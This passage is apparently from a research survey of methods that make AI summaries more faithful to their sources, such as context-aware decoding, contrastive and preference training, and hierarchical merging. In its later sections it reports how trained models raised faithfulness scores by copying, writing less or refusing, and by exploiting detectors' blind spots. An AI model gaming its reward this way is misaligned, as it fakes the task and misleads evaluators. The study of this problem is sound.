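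The effect on XSum summaries was tiny. For BART, one automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. van der Poel and colleagues trust the first score more because its detector was trained on XSum, but they didn't have people check the summaries. The new method had mixed results on their example article, about a drunk driver who killed an off-duty police support officer on a motorbike. It changed BART's "a man" to "a drink-driver", which is more informative and still correct, but it led a smaller model to write, wrongly, that the driver had hit a car and killed a couple.

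In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) compare each word's probability given the source with its probability given only the source's general subject, so as to penalise words that are merely typical of a subject such as crime. They also report more faithful summaries on XSum.

### Context-aware decoding

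Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a simpler method called context-aware decoding. A language model first gives every possible next word a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. The method runs the model twice, with and without the source, and combines the logits:

new score = (1 + a) × logit with source − a × logit without source

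The number a sets the strength of the correction, and Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries. Suppose a source wrongly gives Google's founding year as 2001, and the model learned the correct year, 1998, in training. The logits below are invented.

| Next word | Logit with source | Logit without source | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| 1998 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.30 |

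Ordinary decoding would pick 1998, which has the higher logit when the model is given the source, but context-aware decoding picks 2001. If these were the only two options, context-aware decoding would raise the probability of 2001 from 45% to 61%.

The new score also equals the logit with the source plus *a* times the amount by which the source raised the logit. A word that is equally likely with or without the source keeps its score, and a word that the source makes more likely gets a higher one. Two weaknesses are easier to see in this form.

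The first is that the method can't detect when a word taken from the source is in the wrong place. Suppose the model is about to name the person who warned about the fares, and gives "Ruth", the wrong name, a logit of 2.2 and "Joan" 2.0. Without the transcript, both names have a logit of 0. The new scores are 3.3 and 3.0, so Ruth's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Misrepresentations were far more common than additions in the news summaries that Ravichander and colleagues examined, and context-aware decoding has no obvious way to correct most misrepresentations.

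The second is that it can promote an irrelevant word. If the right word has logits of 3.0 and 2.5, its new score is 3.25. An irrelevant word from the source with logits of 1.8 and −2.0 scores 3.7, so it ranks higher.

### Measured gains

Shi and colleagues tested the method with eight models on two news collections, and it improved every model's scores. The table gives three of the models' scores on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

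| Model | CNN/DailyMail: ordinary | Context-aware | XSum: ordinary | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 81.7 | 87.0 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 | 87.8 | 47.7 | 66.4 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 | 93.1 | 29.8 | 35.0 |

They also tested direct conflicts by asking questions about documents in which other researchers had replaced the correct answer with a different name. LLaMA 30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method, using a stronger correction (a = 1). FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, already gave the document's answer 73.0% of the time and improved only to 77.1%.

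Some of the gain on summaries may come simply from making word choice less random, since random choice is itself a source of errors. Shi and colleagues had the models choose words partly at random from the most probable ones, and multiplying the logits by 1.5 tends to concentrate probability on the leading candidates. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, always chose the highest-scoring word instead. In their tests with a newer model, Llama 3 70B, context-aware decoding slightly lowered the scores on both news collections.

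Their own method, AdaCAD, adjusts the correction for each word. It sets a to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the source, which ranges from 0 when they are the same to 1 when they are completely different. For summaries, they kept a at 0.3 or above, because the first words are often so generic that the source hardly affects them. The table gives scores from AlignScore, another automatic measure of consistency. The last two columns use the interviews and council meetings from Tang and colleagues.

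| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Main topics | Marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 91.4 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| Context-aware decoding | 91.0 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 73.6 |
| AdaCAD | 95.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 75.8 |

The largest gains were on marginal topics, where models most often add outside information. Most of that improvement came from comparing the model's predictions with and without the source. Adjusting the strength of this comparison for each word contributed about two points.

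In one example, the topic was the 2016 fiscal year, and a speaker at a council meeting had only introduced a budget report. Ordinary decoding added the date on which the year ended. Context-aware decoding copied the speaker's words and then continued the transcript with an invented speech by the city manager. AdaCAD produced a summary saying that the council had "received and filed" the report. Even this goes slightly beyond the lines of transcript printed in the paper. But the phrase is common in council minutes, and the model may have used it to interpret a garbled sentence, which would be a helpful use of prior knowledge.

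The adaptive method has a drawback when the source contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Wang and colleagues compared questions about documents that contradicted Llama 3 70B's stored knowledge with questions about documents that agreed with it.

| Method | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% correct | 88.2% correct |
| Context-aware decoding | 79.6% | 64.0% |
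| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoided most of the damage where there was no conflict, but achieved less than half of the gain where there was one. On the study's five sets of questions without planted conflicts, Llama 3 70B averaged 68.6% with ordinary decoding and 68.4% with AdaCAD. The method therefore seems most useful when a model's memory is likely to interfere. It did not reduce the errors at the end of Llama's long summaries. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a more recent attempt to keep this kind of decoding from making answers worse.

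Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, add a third set of logits, which the model computes from the source's most important sentences. A small, separately trained network weights the three sets at each word. On CNN/DailyMail, SARA raised the FactKB score of a Llama 2 chat model from 91.3 to 94.0, but context-aware decoding alone reached 93.1. The network's training also rewarded high FactKB scores, so the additional 0.9-point gain may reflect training on the metric more than better summaries.

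*SARA* found that context-aware decoding generally raised FactKB scores less for instruction-tuned models than for older models without instruction tuning. Across its three collections, the gains were 1 to 8 points for two instruction-tuned models and 4 to 13 points for two older ones. The benefit may be smaller still for today's strongest models, but this is hard to test because the method needs the model's logits. Wang and colleagues note that companies often don't provide logits for models that customers can use only over the internet. None of these decoding studies tested current models, and the evidence for their gains on summaries comes mainly from automatic scores.

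### Telling the model to use only the source

Anyone can add an instruction to a prompt, with any model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which carefully designed prompts made language models considerably more faithful to a supplied text. Shi and colleagues objected in 2023 that such prompts worked only with large instruction-tuned models, but this limitation matters much less now that most people use such models.

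Telling a model to use only the source doesn't stop all additions, however. In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 often relied on outside knowledge even though the prompt, taken from Vectara's leaderboard, asked for a summary based only on the passage. GPT-4 also added unsupported statements to its emergency summaries despite a similar instruction. Neither study tested the same model without the instruction, so the instruction may have prevented many other additions.

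A blanket ban on outside knowledge, if obeyed literally, would also prevent reasonable interpretation, such as turning "Heathrow" into "London". Ding and colleagues deal with part of this problem by treating knowledge of the language as part of every document. A prompt could similarly allow the model to explain words in the source but forbid new names, dates, numbers and events. It could also list the cases where the model is most likely to add material, such as a topic that was barely discussed in the meeting.

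### Outside sources used only for checking

Outside knowledge can also come in after the summary is finished. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, propose a system that checks a news summary against several sources:

1. A language model extracts up to ten claims from the summary.
2. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results.
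3. Two other language models each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
4. If the average rating is above 0.5, the first model corrects the claim, changing as few words as possible.
5. The system repeats the process up to three times.

The researchers tested it on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error. A language model rated each summary's factuality from 0 to 100.

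| Summaries | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 81 | 82 |
| 43 without an error | 99 | 99 |
| 57 with a planted error | 67 | 69 |

The system left accurate summaries unchanged, but it also left most of the errors in place. As estimated by a separate entailment model, the average probability that a faulty summary contradicted the correct version fell from 72% to 69% after correction. With a Llama model extracting and correcting the claims instead, the system made no changes.

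Xie and Ni also report that an older method, which corrects summaries using Bing searches, scored 60, compared with 81 for uncorrected summaries. They took the 60 from another study, so it may reflect different summaries or a different judge. The comparison is at most weak evidence that corrections based on web searches can make summaries worse.

Human ratings were more favourable. Three people rated 50 summaries on a five-point scale, and the average for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08. This rise is hard to reconcile with how few summaries the system changed. If it had changed five of the 50, those five would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each.

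The study doesn't show that the outside sources helped, because it didn't include a version of the system that checked only the article. The 2,000-character limit would also cover only about 5% of a typical 10,000-token meeting transcript, so the system would have to check most of the summary against Wikipedia and the web.

Checking against outside sources can also make a summary less faithful. If Joan had misread the fares, a system that corrected her figure would misreport what she said. For minutes, it would be better to keep her statement and note the discrepancy. A checker that relied on web evidence would also accept the remark about the World Exposition.

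## Training objectives that target factual consistency

Ordinary training rewards a model for reproducing every word of a reference summary, whether or not the source supports it. Several methods change the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, to take into account whether the source supports the summary. These methods require more computation during training, but most of them, unlike context-aware decoding, add none when the model writes a summary.

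### Dropping bad training examples

Kang and Hashimoto exploit the higher loss of headlines that add facts in a method called loss truncation:

1. Train the model on all the examples in the ordinary way, until its losses become informative.
2. Estimate, from the last 10,000 examples, the cut-off above which a chosen fraction c of the losses fall.
3. Continue training, but ignore every example whose loss is above the cut-off.

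The method needs neither labels nor a detector. For the Gigaword headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, so the later training ignored more than half of the examples, although only 35% of the headlines they had read contained added facts.

To write a headline, Kang and Hashimoto sampled many candidates from the trained model and picked one at random from the most probable tenth. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The average was 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search and 3.63 for the journalists' headlines. They didn't apply the same selection to the ordinary model, so some of the gain may come from the selection rather than the training. The selected headlines were also much less varied, though variety matters little in meeting minutes.

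High loss is only a rough sign of an error, because a correct but unusual headline is also hard to predict. In Goyal and colleagues' XSum experiments, ignoring whole summaries with a high loss did not help.

Researchers can instead use an inconsistency detector to select training examples. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model to check the reference summaries in XSum and removed every example that failed, leaving 60% of the collection. Human raters judged 31.3% of summaries from the model trained on the filtered data to be fully supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

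### Showing the model what errors look like

Contrastive training gives the model correct and faulty summaries of the same article and teaches it to tell them apart. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, add a second term to the ordinary loss. For each pair of correct summaries i and j, the term is

−log [exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)]

Here sᵢⱼ measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two summaries are, and k runs over all the other summaries of the article, correct and faulty. Suppose "Karim will book the flights" has a similarity of 0.9 to a correct paraphrase and 0.8 to the false summary "Ruth will book the flights". The term is 0.64. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.1, the term falls to 0.37.

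Cao and Wang used each reference and a paraphrase of it, made by translating it into German and back, as correct summaries. They produced faulty ones by swapping names, by having a model fill in blanks or rewrite the end of a reference, and by collecting a summariser's output where it had assigned a low probability to a name or number. The faulty summaries taken from the summariser's output worked best on XSum.

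Three judges compared the contrastive model's summaries of 100 articles from each collection with those of an ordinary BART model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they judged the contrastive model better, equal or worse.

| Collection | Consistency: better | Equal | Worse | Informativeness: better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 31.3 | 61.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 78.3 | 13.0 |
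| CNN/DailyMail | 20.0 | 77.7 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 75.7 | 8.7 |

Consistency clearly improved, though summaries on XSum lost a little information. But the method treats the references as correct, and most of XSum's are not. Roit and colleagues later had people rate summaries from this model, and only 28.3% were fully supported, not far above the 23.6% for the references.

Most of the words in a faulty summary are usually fine. In the faulty CNN/DailyMail summaries that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for Huang and colleagues, only about 8% of the tokens belonged to an error. Their study of October 2025 therefore penalises only the wrong words. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote 111,897 training summaries of news articles and short chats, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. In the most stable version, called unlikelihood training, the loss for a summary is

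- −(1 − ε) Σ log p(token), over all tokens, if GPT-4o found no error
- −ε Σ log(1 − p(token)), over the marked tokens only, if it found one

where ε sets the weight of the faulty summaries. A marked word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the second sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11.

A simpler version reverses the sign of the ordinary loss for marked words. That loss has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by pushing those words' probabilities towards zero. This version worked only when the faulty summaries had a weight of 0.01, and larger weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text. In a third version, the researchers trained one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on faulty ones, then added part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracted part of the second's.

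The table gives GPT-4o's consistency ratings, out of 5, for summaries of chats from the SAMSum dataset. The baseline is a model trained only on the faithful summaries.

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Unlikelihood | Adding and subtracting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

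GPT-4o both marked the errors and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to write summaries that GPT-4o rates highly. AlignScore, which was not used in training, also rose for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.900 to 0.918 with unlikelihood training and 0.928 with the third version. Nobody checked GPT-4o's labels or evaluated the summaries by hand.

In the dialogue about the balloons, a model trained only on faithful summaries swapped the speakers' roles. After unlikelihood training, the summary correctly stated that Robert asked for the shop's address. The third version stated that Pam wanted help with shopping, cooking and cleaning, all of which she meant to do herself.

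### Rewarding summaries that the source entails

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Roit and colleagues based the reward on an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the source entails the summary. On its own, such a reward would favour empty statements like "A meeting took place". They therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which had already learned to summarise. Over a whole summary y of a source x, the reward is

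R = (1 − α) log P(x entails y) + α log [P_start(y | x) / P_new(y | x)]

The second term becomes negative when the new model gives y a higher probability than the starting model did, and α sets its weight.

Two statements about the invented meeting show how α affects the reward. The false statement, "The team will move to a smaller floor", has an entailment probability of 0.3, and the new model assigns it the same probability as the starting model did. The accurate statement, "Joan suggested a smaller floor", has an entailment probability of 0.9, but the new model assigns it ten times the probability that the starting model did. With α at 0.1, the false statement's reward is −1.08 and the accurate statement's is −0.33, so the accurate one scores higher. With α at 0.5, the rewards would be −0.60 and −1.20, and the penalty would give the false statement the higher score.

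Once a starting model exists, the method of Roit and colleagues needs only source documents and a general entailment model, not reference summaries. They used 11-billion-parameter T5 models for both the summariser and the entailment model. On XSum, three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model.

| Measure | Starting model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
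| Covers the important points, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Accepted by the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The share of supported summaries more than doubled, which is strong evidence because people judged the summaries. The two trained models also differed in how randomly they picked words, so α may not explain the whole difference between them.

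The researchers then examined 60 summaries whose result from the entailment model had changed during training, usually from fail to pass. In 27, the summariser had left out a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. In 13, it had used a broader description, such as astronauts having "returned to Earth" instead of having landed in Florida.

The method's main drawback is that it depends on large models. A version of T5 with 220 million parameters raised its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

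### Learning from pairs of summaries

Preference learning needs only to know which of two summaries is better. The most common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. If w is the better summary, l the worse one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), its loss is

−log σ(β × {log [P_new(w | x) / P_start(w | x)] − log [P_new(l | x) / P_start(l | x)]})

The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of w relative to that of l, with both probabilities measured against those of the starting model. The parameter β controls how strongly the loss constrains the new model to stay close to the starting model.

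*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2025) uses factual consistency detectors to build preference pairs. The model generates two similar summaries of a source, for instance the two most probable ones from beam search. For each summary, SBERTScore compares its meaning with the source, and SummaC measures whether the source entails it. A pair goes into the training data only if both detectors score the same summary higher.

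| Summary A | Summary B | SBERTScore (A, B) | SummaC (A, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan warned about the fares. | Ruth warned about the fares. | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.35 | Keep, with A as the better one |
| The lease runs out in September. | The office lease ends in September. | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.90 | Discard |

Before training, the new and starting models are identical, so the loss for the first pair is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the sentence about Joan by 1 and lowers that of the sentence about Ruth by 2, the loss falls to 0.55 when β is 0.1.

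The filter discarded 27% to 37% of the pairs. The researchers tested the method on XSum and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, and measured consistency with AlignScore, which they had not used to choose the pairs.

| Model | XSum: before | After | TL;DR: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4 billion parameters | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
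| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

BART and GPT-J, which had first been trained on the datasets' reference summaries, improved the most. The two newer models, which were only prompted, improved by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Much of the benefit on XSum may therefore come from undoing tendencies that models learned from the reference summaries.

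The summaries were less appealing overall after training. GPT-4o mini compared 500 pairs per collection and preferred the trained Llama and DeepSeek models' summaries to those of the starting models only 39% to 43% of the time. Its explanations suggested that the starting models gave more detail. Ye and colleagues consider much of that detail unnecessary, but they didn't ask human readers.

Preference pairs can also come from revision. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) has a model refine its own discharge instructions for hospital patients with guidance from hallucination detectors, then applies DPO to the resulting pairs.

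### Checking expected topics in a dialogue

A court's summary of a loan dispute has to cover certain points, such as the interest rate and any repayments. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dialogue Inspectional Summarization with Factual Inconsistency Awareness*, built such expectations into the loss for summaries of trial transcripts:

L = L_summary + λ₁ L_aspects + λ₂ L_missing

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term penalises the model when its internal state, as it writes the summary, doesn't predict which of 12 aspects, such as "repayment behaviour", belong in the case. The third trains the model to predict which of 14 kinds of detail, such as the loan's start date, the case requires but the dialogue lacks. A judge can then look up the missing details in the written evidence.

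The method is labour-intensive, because legal experts had to define the aspects and label 45,531 cases. Five annotators scored summaries of 100 cases for factual consistency from 1 to 5. The extra terms in the training objective raised PEGASUS's average only from 3.84 to 3.93, while the judges' own texts scored 4.25.

In one trial over a loan, ordinary PEGASUS invented a start date for it and wrote that the borrower had repaid nothing. With the new objective, the model left the date out, flagged it as missing and correctly reported that the borrower had paid interest until December 2014. In another case, the new model covered the delivery of the money, which PEGASUS had omitted, but gave the wrong amounts. The objective checks whether the model predicts a topic, not whether its statements about that topic are true. For meeting minutes, the topics might be decisions, deadlines and the people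 responsible, but someone would have to label thousands of meetings.

A newer method for dialogue replaces such labels with a general judge. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, first train a model to reason about who said and meant what, using examples from DeepSeek-V3. They then apply GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several summaries of the same dialogue. The reward combines the summary's length, its word overlap and similarity of meaning with the reference, and the judge's score. Within that score, covering key information counts for 40% and faithfulness for 20%. Taken at face value, these weights make faithfulness only about 7% of the total reward. They report clear gains in faithfulness on SAMSum, as measured by the open version of HHEM, and scores on the older metrics that match strong existing methods.

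### Copying and saying less

A model can raise almost any faithfulness score without understanding the source better, because copied sentences are nearly always supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express this for answers based on retrieved passages. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support, then the faithfulness score is

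R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In one human-labelled collection, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of newly written ones. At those rates, a model that goes from copying 20% of its sentences to copying 80% would cut its overall error rate from about 10% to 4%, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. Copying also works poorly for transcripts. "Yes, by Friday" is a faithful quotation from the invented meeting, but readers can't understand it without the question it answers.

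In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) devised a test of faithfulness that accounts for copying. They measured coverage, the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source, and sorted training examples into four groups by the coverage of their reference summaries. They trained a separate BART model on each group, without any special objective. On Gigaword, the four models' coverage ranged from 50% to 87%, and people judged 72% to 89% of their summaries faithful. A new method passes the test if it is more faithful than these control models would be at the same coverage.

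The table shows how many percentage points each method scored above or below straight lines drawn between the controls. The two Wikihow columns in the paper's table of controls appear to be swapped, and the calculation corrects for this.

| Method | Gigaword (news headlines) | Wikihow (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −3.8 | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Training only on words that a detector accepts | −1.2 | +0.3 |
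| Selecting among the controls' summaries | +2.5 | +1.2 |

Loss truncation was more faithful than ordinary training, but no better than a control trained on references that copied more from the source. Training only on accepted words beat that control on Wikihow, but by a margin too small to mean much. Even the selector's lead is uncertain, because three people judged each of 200 summaries per system, which leaves a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

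The controls are also a demanding comparison, because choosing references that reuse the article's words itself filters out some bad examples. Such references are less likely to add facts that aren't in the article.

The selector is a detector trained on human labels. Among the four control summaries, it picks the least copied one that it classifies as faithful. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements instead on Gigaword, 98% of the selected summaries were faithful, with a coverage of 64% compared with 76% for ordinary training. Summaries can therefore be more faithful without copying more, if the faithful ones can be reliably identified.

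None of the newer summarisation studies compared its method with controls like these, so none has passed the full test. Roit and colleagues provide the best partial evidence. Their method raised coverage on XSum by 6 points and the share of supported summaries by 29 points. Even at the steepest point of the Gigaword curve, 6 more points of coverage would add less than 5 points of faithfulness. The two datasets differ, but copying is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The summaries became 18% shorter and often dropped details, but raters found that they included the important points more often.

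Ye and colleagues' results are harder to defend, because GPT-4o mini preferred the starting models' summaries, which were more detailed. Huang and colleagues don't report copying or length in their main results. Cao and Wang's judges found that the contrastive model often replaced errors with correct content instead of just deleting them, which counts against the objection. However, Cao and Wang didn't compare systems at equal levels of copying.

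Pham and colleagues show that training can go badly wrong when answers have several sentences. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise the share of supported sentences and tried several common safeguards. The table gives their results on one set of questions.

| Training | Faithfulness score | Words copied | Answer length in words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% |
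| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% |

Every version raised the score partly by copying more, writing less or refusing to answer. With plain GRPO, the share of answers containing the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The penalty for drift, similar to the one Roit and colleagues used, stopped the extra copying but not the shorter answers or the refusals. The penalty may have worked better on XSum because a one-sentence summary can be shortened less.

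The starting model also affects how much a summariser copies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, models that had learned to summarise before reward training ended up copying 6% of their sentences from Reddit posts and 30% from news, far less than models that had not.

Pham and colleagues' own remedy is to reward sentences individually. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copying it, the passages support it, and it adds information that is not in the question. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the score of its whole answer, so it also rewards copied sentences in good answers.

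The researchers tested four models on five collections. In the median case, an independent judge model found 38% fewer errors per self-written sentence, and the answers contained 46% more self-written sentences that were supported. Human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. Two language models rated the answers about as good overall as those from before training. These results are the most direct answer to the objection about copying, but they come from question answering, and the method has not yet been tested on summaries.

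### Learning a detector's blind spots

Training against a detector does not discourage errors that the detector accepts. The entailment model used to train Roit and colleagues' best model rejected only about 5% of its summaries, but human raters found 43% not fully supported. Of 39 faulty summaries examined, 28 had small additions such as names, numbers and job titles. One called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The entailment model had accepted most of these, so further training on its verdicts was unlikely to remove them.

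However, training only slightly widened the gap between the entailment model's acceptance rate and the raters', from 37 points to 38. The model's rate rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so most of the measured improvement was real.

Selecting summaries by a single score can be less successful. *CLIFF* includes a system that picks the candidate scored highest by the detector FactCC. On XSum, this raised the average FactCC score from 23.9 to 38.5, but scores from a question-answering detector did not improve. Cao and Wang noticed that the system sometimes chose summaries with peculiar words that happened to raise the FactCC score. Their judges still found the selected summaries more consistent than ordinary ones in 24% of comparisons and less consistent in 5%, so selecting by FactCC was partly useful.

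Scores can also become less useful as summaries improve. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), ROUGE matched people's choices between ordinary models' summaries about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human preferences, it matched about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

One remedy is to combine detectors that make different mistakes. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that choosing summaries by one metric often lowers their scores on others, so it combines several metrics, with weights fitted to human judgements. Ye and colleagues' results support this approach for training. Training with a single detector lowered AlignScore below the starting model's in 13 of 32 runs, while training with both raised it in all 16 runs, even without the filter for disagreements. Adding the filter raised the score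 further in 11 runs and lowered it in five.

Combining detectors can't correct an error that all of them miss. In the pair about Joan and Ruth, the changed name might barely affect a measure of similarity in meaning, so the right preference would depend on the entailment model. Evaluating with a detector that wasn't used in training helps expose such problems, as long as it doesn't share the same weaknesses. Human ratings are the safest check, but neither Ye and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues used them.

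### No tests on long transcripts

None of these methods was tested on long transcripts. The Gigaword sources average about 31 words, Ye and colleagues' articles and posts average about 430 and 310 words, and Mei and colleagues set a 2,048-token limit for training on dialogues. Gan and colleagues came closest to long meetings by using records of court trials. A trial of one or two hours can contain 10,000 to 30,000 words, but the records in their data averaged only 724 tokens, less than a tenth of the average meeting in OmniCSEval, and their basic model read at most 50 turns.

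Longer summaries would also make the training signal less precise. Roit and colleagues give one reward to a whole summary, which works when the summary is a single sentence. If a summary of a meeting states 22 facts and one is wrong, the 21 correct facts get the same reward as the wrong one. Preference pairs have a similar problem when the two summaries contain different errors. Marking the faulty words, as Huang and colleagues do, or rewarding each sentence separately should suit long summaries better.

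Either approach needs a detector that can read the whole transcript and find errors in the summary. GPT-4o often misjudged the meeting summaries that Wan and colleagues collected, so a model trained on its labels would learn from many wrong ones. Newer detectors may do better, but developers would need to test them on meeting summaries before using them for training.

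## Planning, splitting and checking the summary

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its input, the length of its output and what happens to its draft. Unlike the decoding methods, most of these changes work with models available only through an API.

Suppose the invented meeting lasts two hours and its transcript is 24,000 tokens long. In the first few minutes, Karim agrees to book the flights by Friday. Forty minutes later, Ruth tells him to hold off until the venue confirms. Many current models can process the whole transcript at once, but developers may still split it to use a smaller model or get a more detailed summary.

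### Splitting and merging

The usual method, called hierarchical merging, has three steps:

1. Cut the transcript into chunks, here three of 8,000 tokens each.
2. Have the model summarise each chunk separately.
3. Have the model combine the partial summaries into one. For very long sources, repeat this step over several levels.

The first partial summary might read "The team will book the flights by Friday", which omits Karim's name. The second might read "Ruth wants to wait for the venue", without specifying what has to wait. Because the model merges them without the transcript, it may present the booking as settled and apply Ruth's remark to the deposit. Each rewrite can also introduce new errors. If each one independently had a 2% chance of getting a given fact wrong, about 6% of facts would be wrong after three rewrites.

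Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to reduce such errors by giving the model passages from the source at the merging step. They tested Llama 3.1 models on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. For one novel, they split each of the 70-billion-parameter model's summaries into claims and checked the claims by hand. The last column below gives the average score on AlignScore, the automatic consistency measure, over all 194 novels.

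| Method | Correct claims | Contradict the novel | Not in the novel | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the text | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 57.9 |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% | 57.8 |
| Merging with citations | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 59.2 |
| Merging with key sentences added | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 58.5 |
| Merging key sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% | 59.7 |

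Adding key source sentences to the partial summaries before merging gave the best result, and merging the key sentences alone gave the worst. The evidence is thin, because the percentages for plain merging and for merging with key sentences added are consistent with as few as 22 claims each, and the difference between them could be three claims. Merging key sentences alone also got the highest AlignScore of the five methods, so a developer relying on that score might have chosen the method that the hand check found least accurate.

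Plain merging was no better than a single pass here, and other results conflict. Wan, Vig and colleagues found that merging made GPT-4o's short summaries less faithful, but Yang and colleagues found that it nearly removed the drop in faithfulness at the end of Llama's long summaries.

### Updating a running summary

A model can instead read the chunks in order and revise one summary as it goes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, includes a typical prompt for this. The prompt gives the model the past summary and the most recent conversation, but none of the older ones.

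In the long meeting, the summary would include the agreement about the flights when the model reached Ruth's reversal, so the model could correct the entry. But it can't recover anything the summary left out. If the first version omitted Karim's name, the model could only guess it or leave it out of later versions. If the flights had also been left out as unimportant, Ruth's "hold off" would have nothing to refer to.

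### Selecting passages first

Another approach is to find the relevant turns and summarise only those. This suits questions such as "What did the team decide about the flights?", but the selected turns must include both the agreement and the reversal for the answer to be correct.

*ReSUM* (Sonali, Varshney and Ekbal, 2026) describes a system of this kind for questions about meetings. One model plans which parts of the transcript to search, a second selects turns, a third writes the summary and a fourth criticises it. The cycle runs up to three times. The best selector found 75.8% of the relevant material, and 64.8% of what it selected was relevant. If a summary needed two turns and the selector had an independent 75.8% chance of finding each, it would find both about 57% of the time.

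Three annotators rated factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The full system averaged 4.5, compared with 3.8 for a model trained on the task without the separate stages and 3.4 for ordinary passage retrieval. A model that was prompted but not trained on the task averaged 1.0, the lowest possible score. This is hard to reconcile with the low error rates that other studies found for prompted models. Sonali and colleagues also trained their selector and writer, so the gain doesn't come from the pipeline alone. When they removed the planner or the critic, they measured only word overlap, so it isn't clear whether either reduced factual errors.

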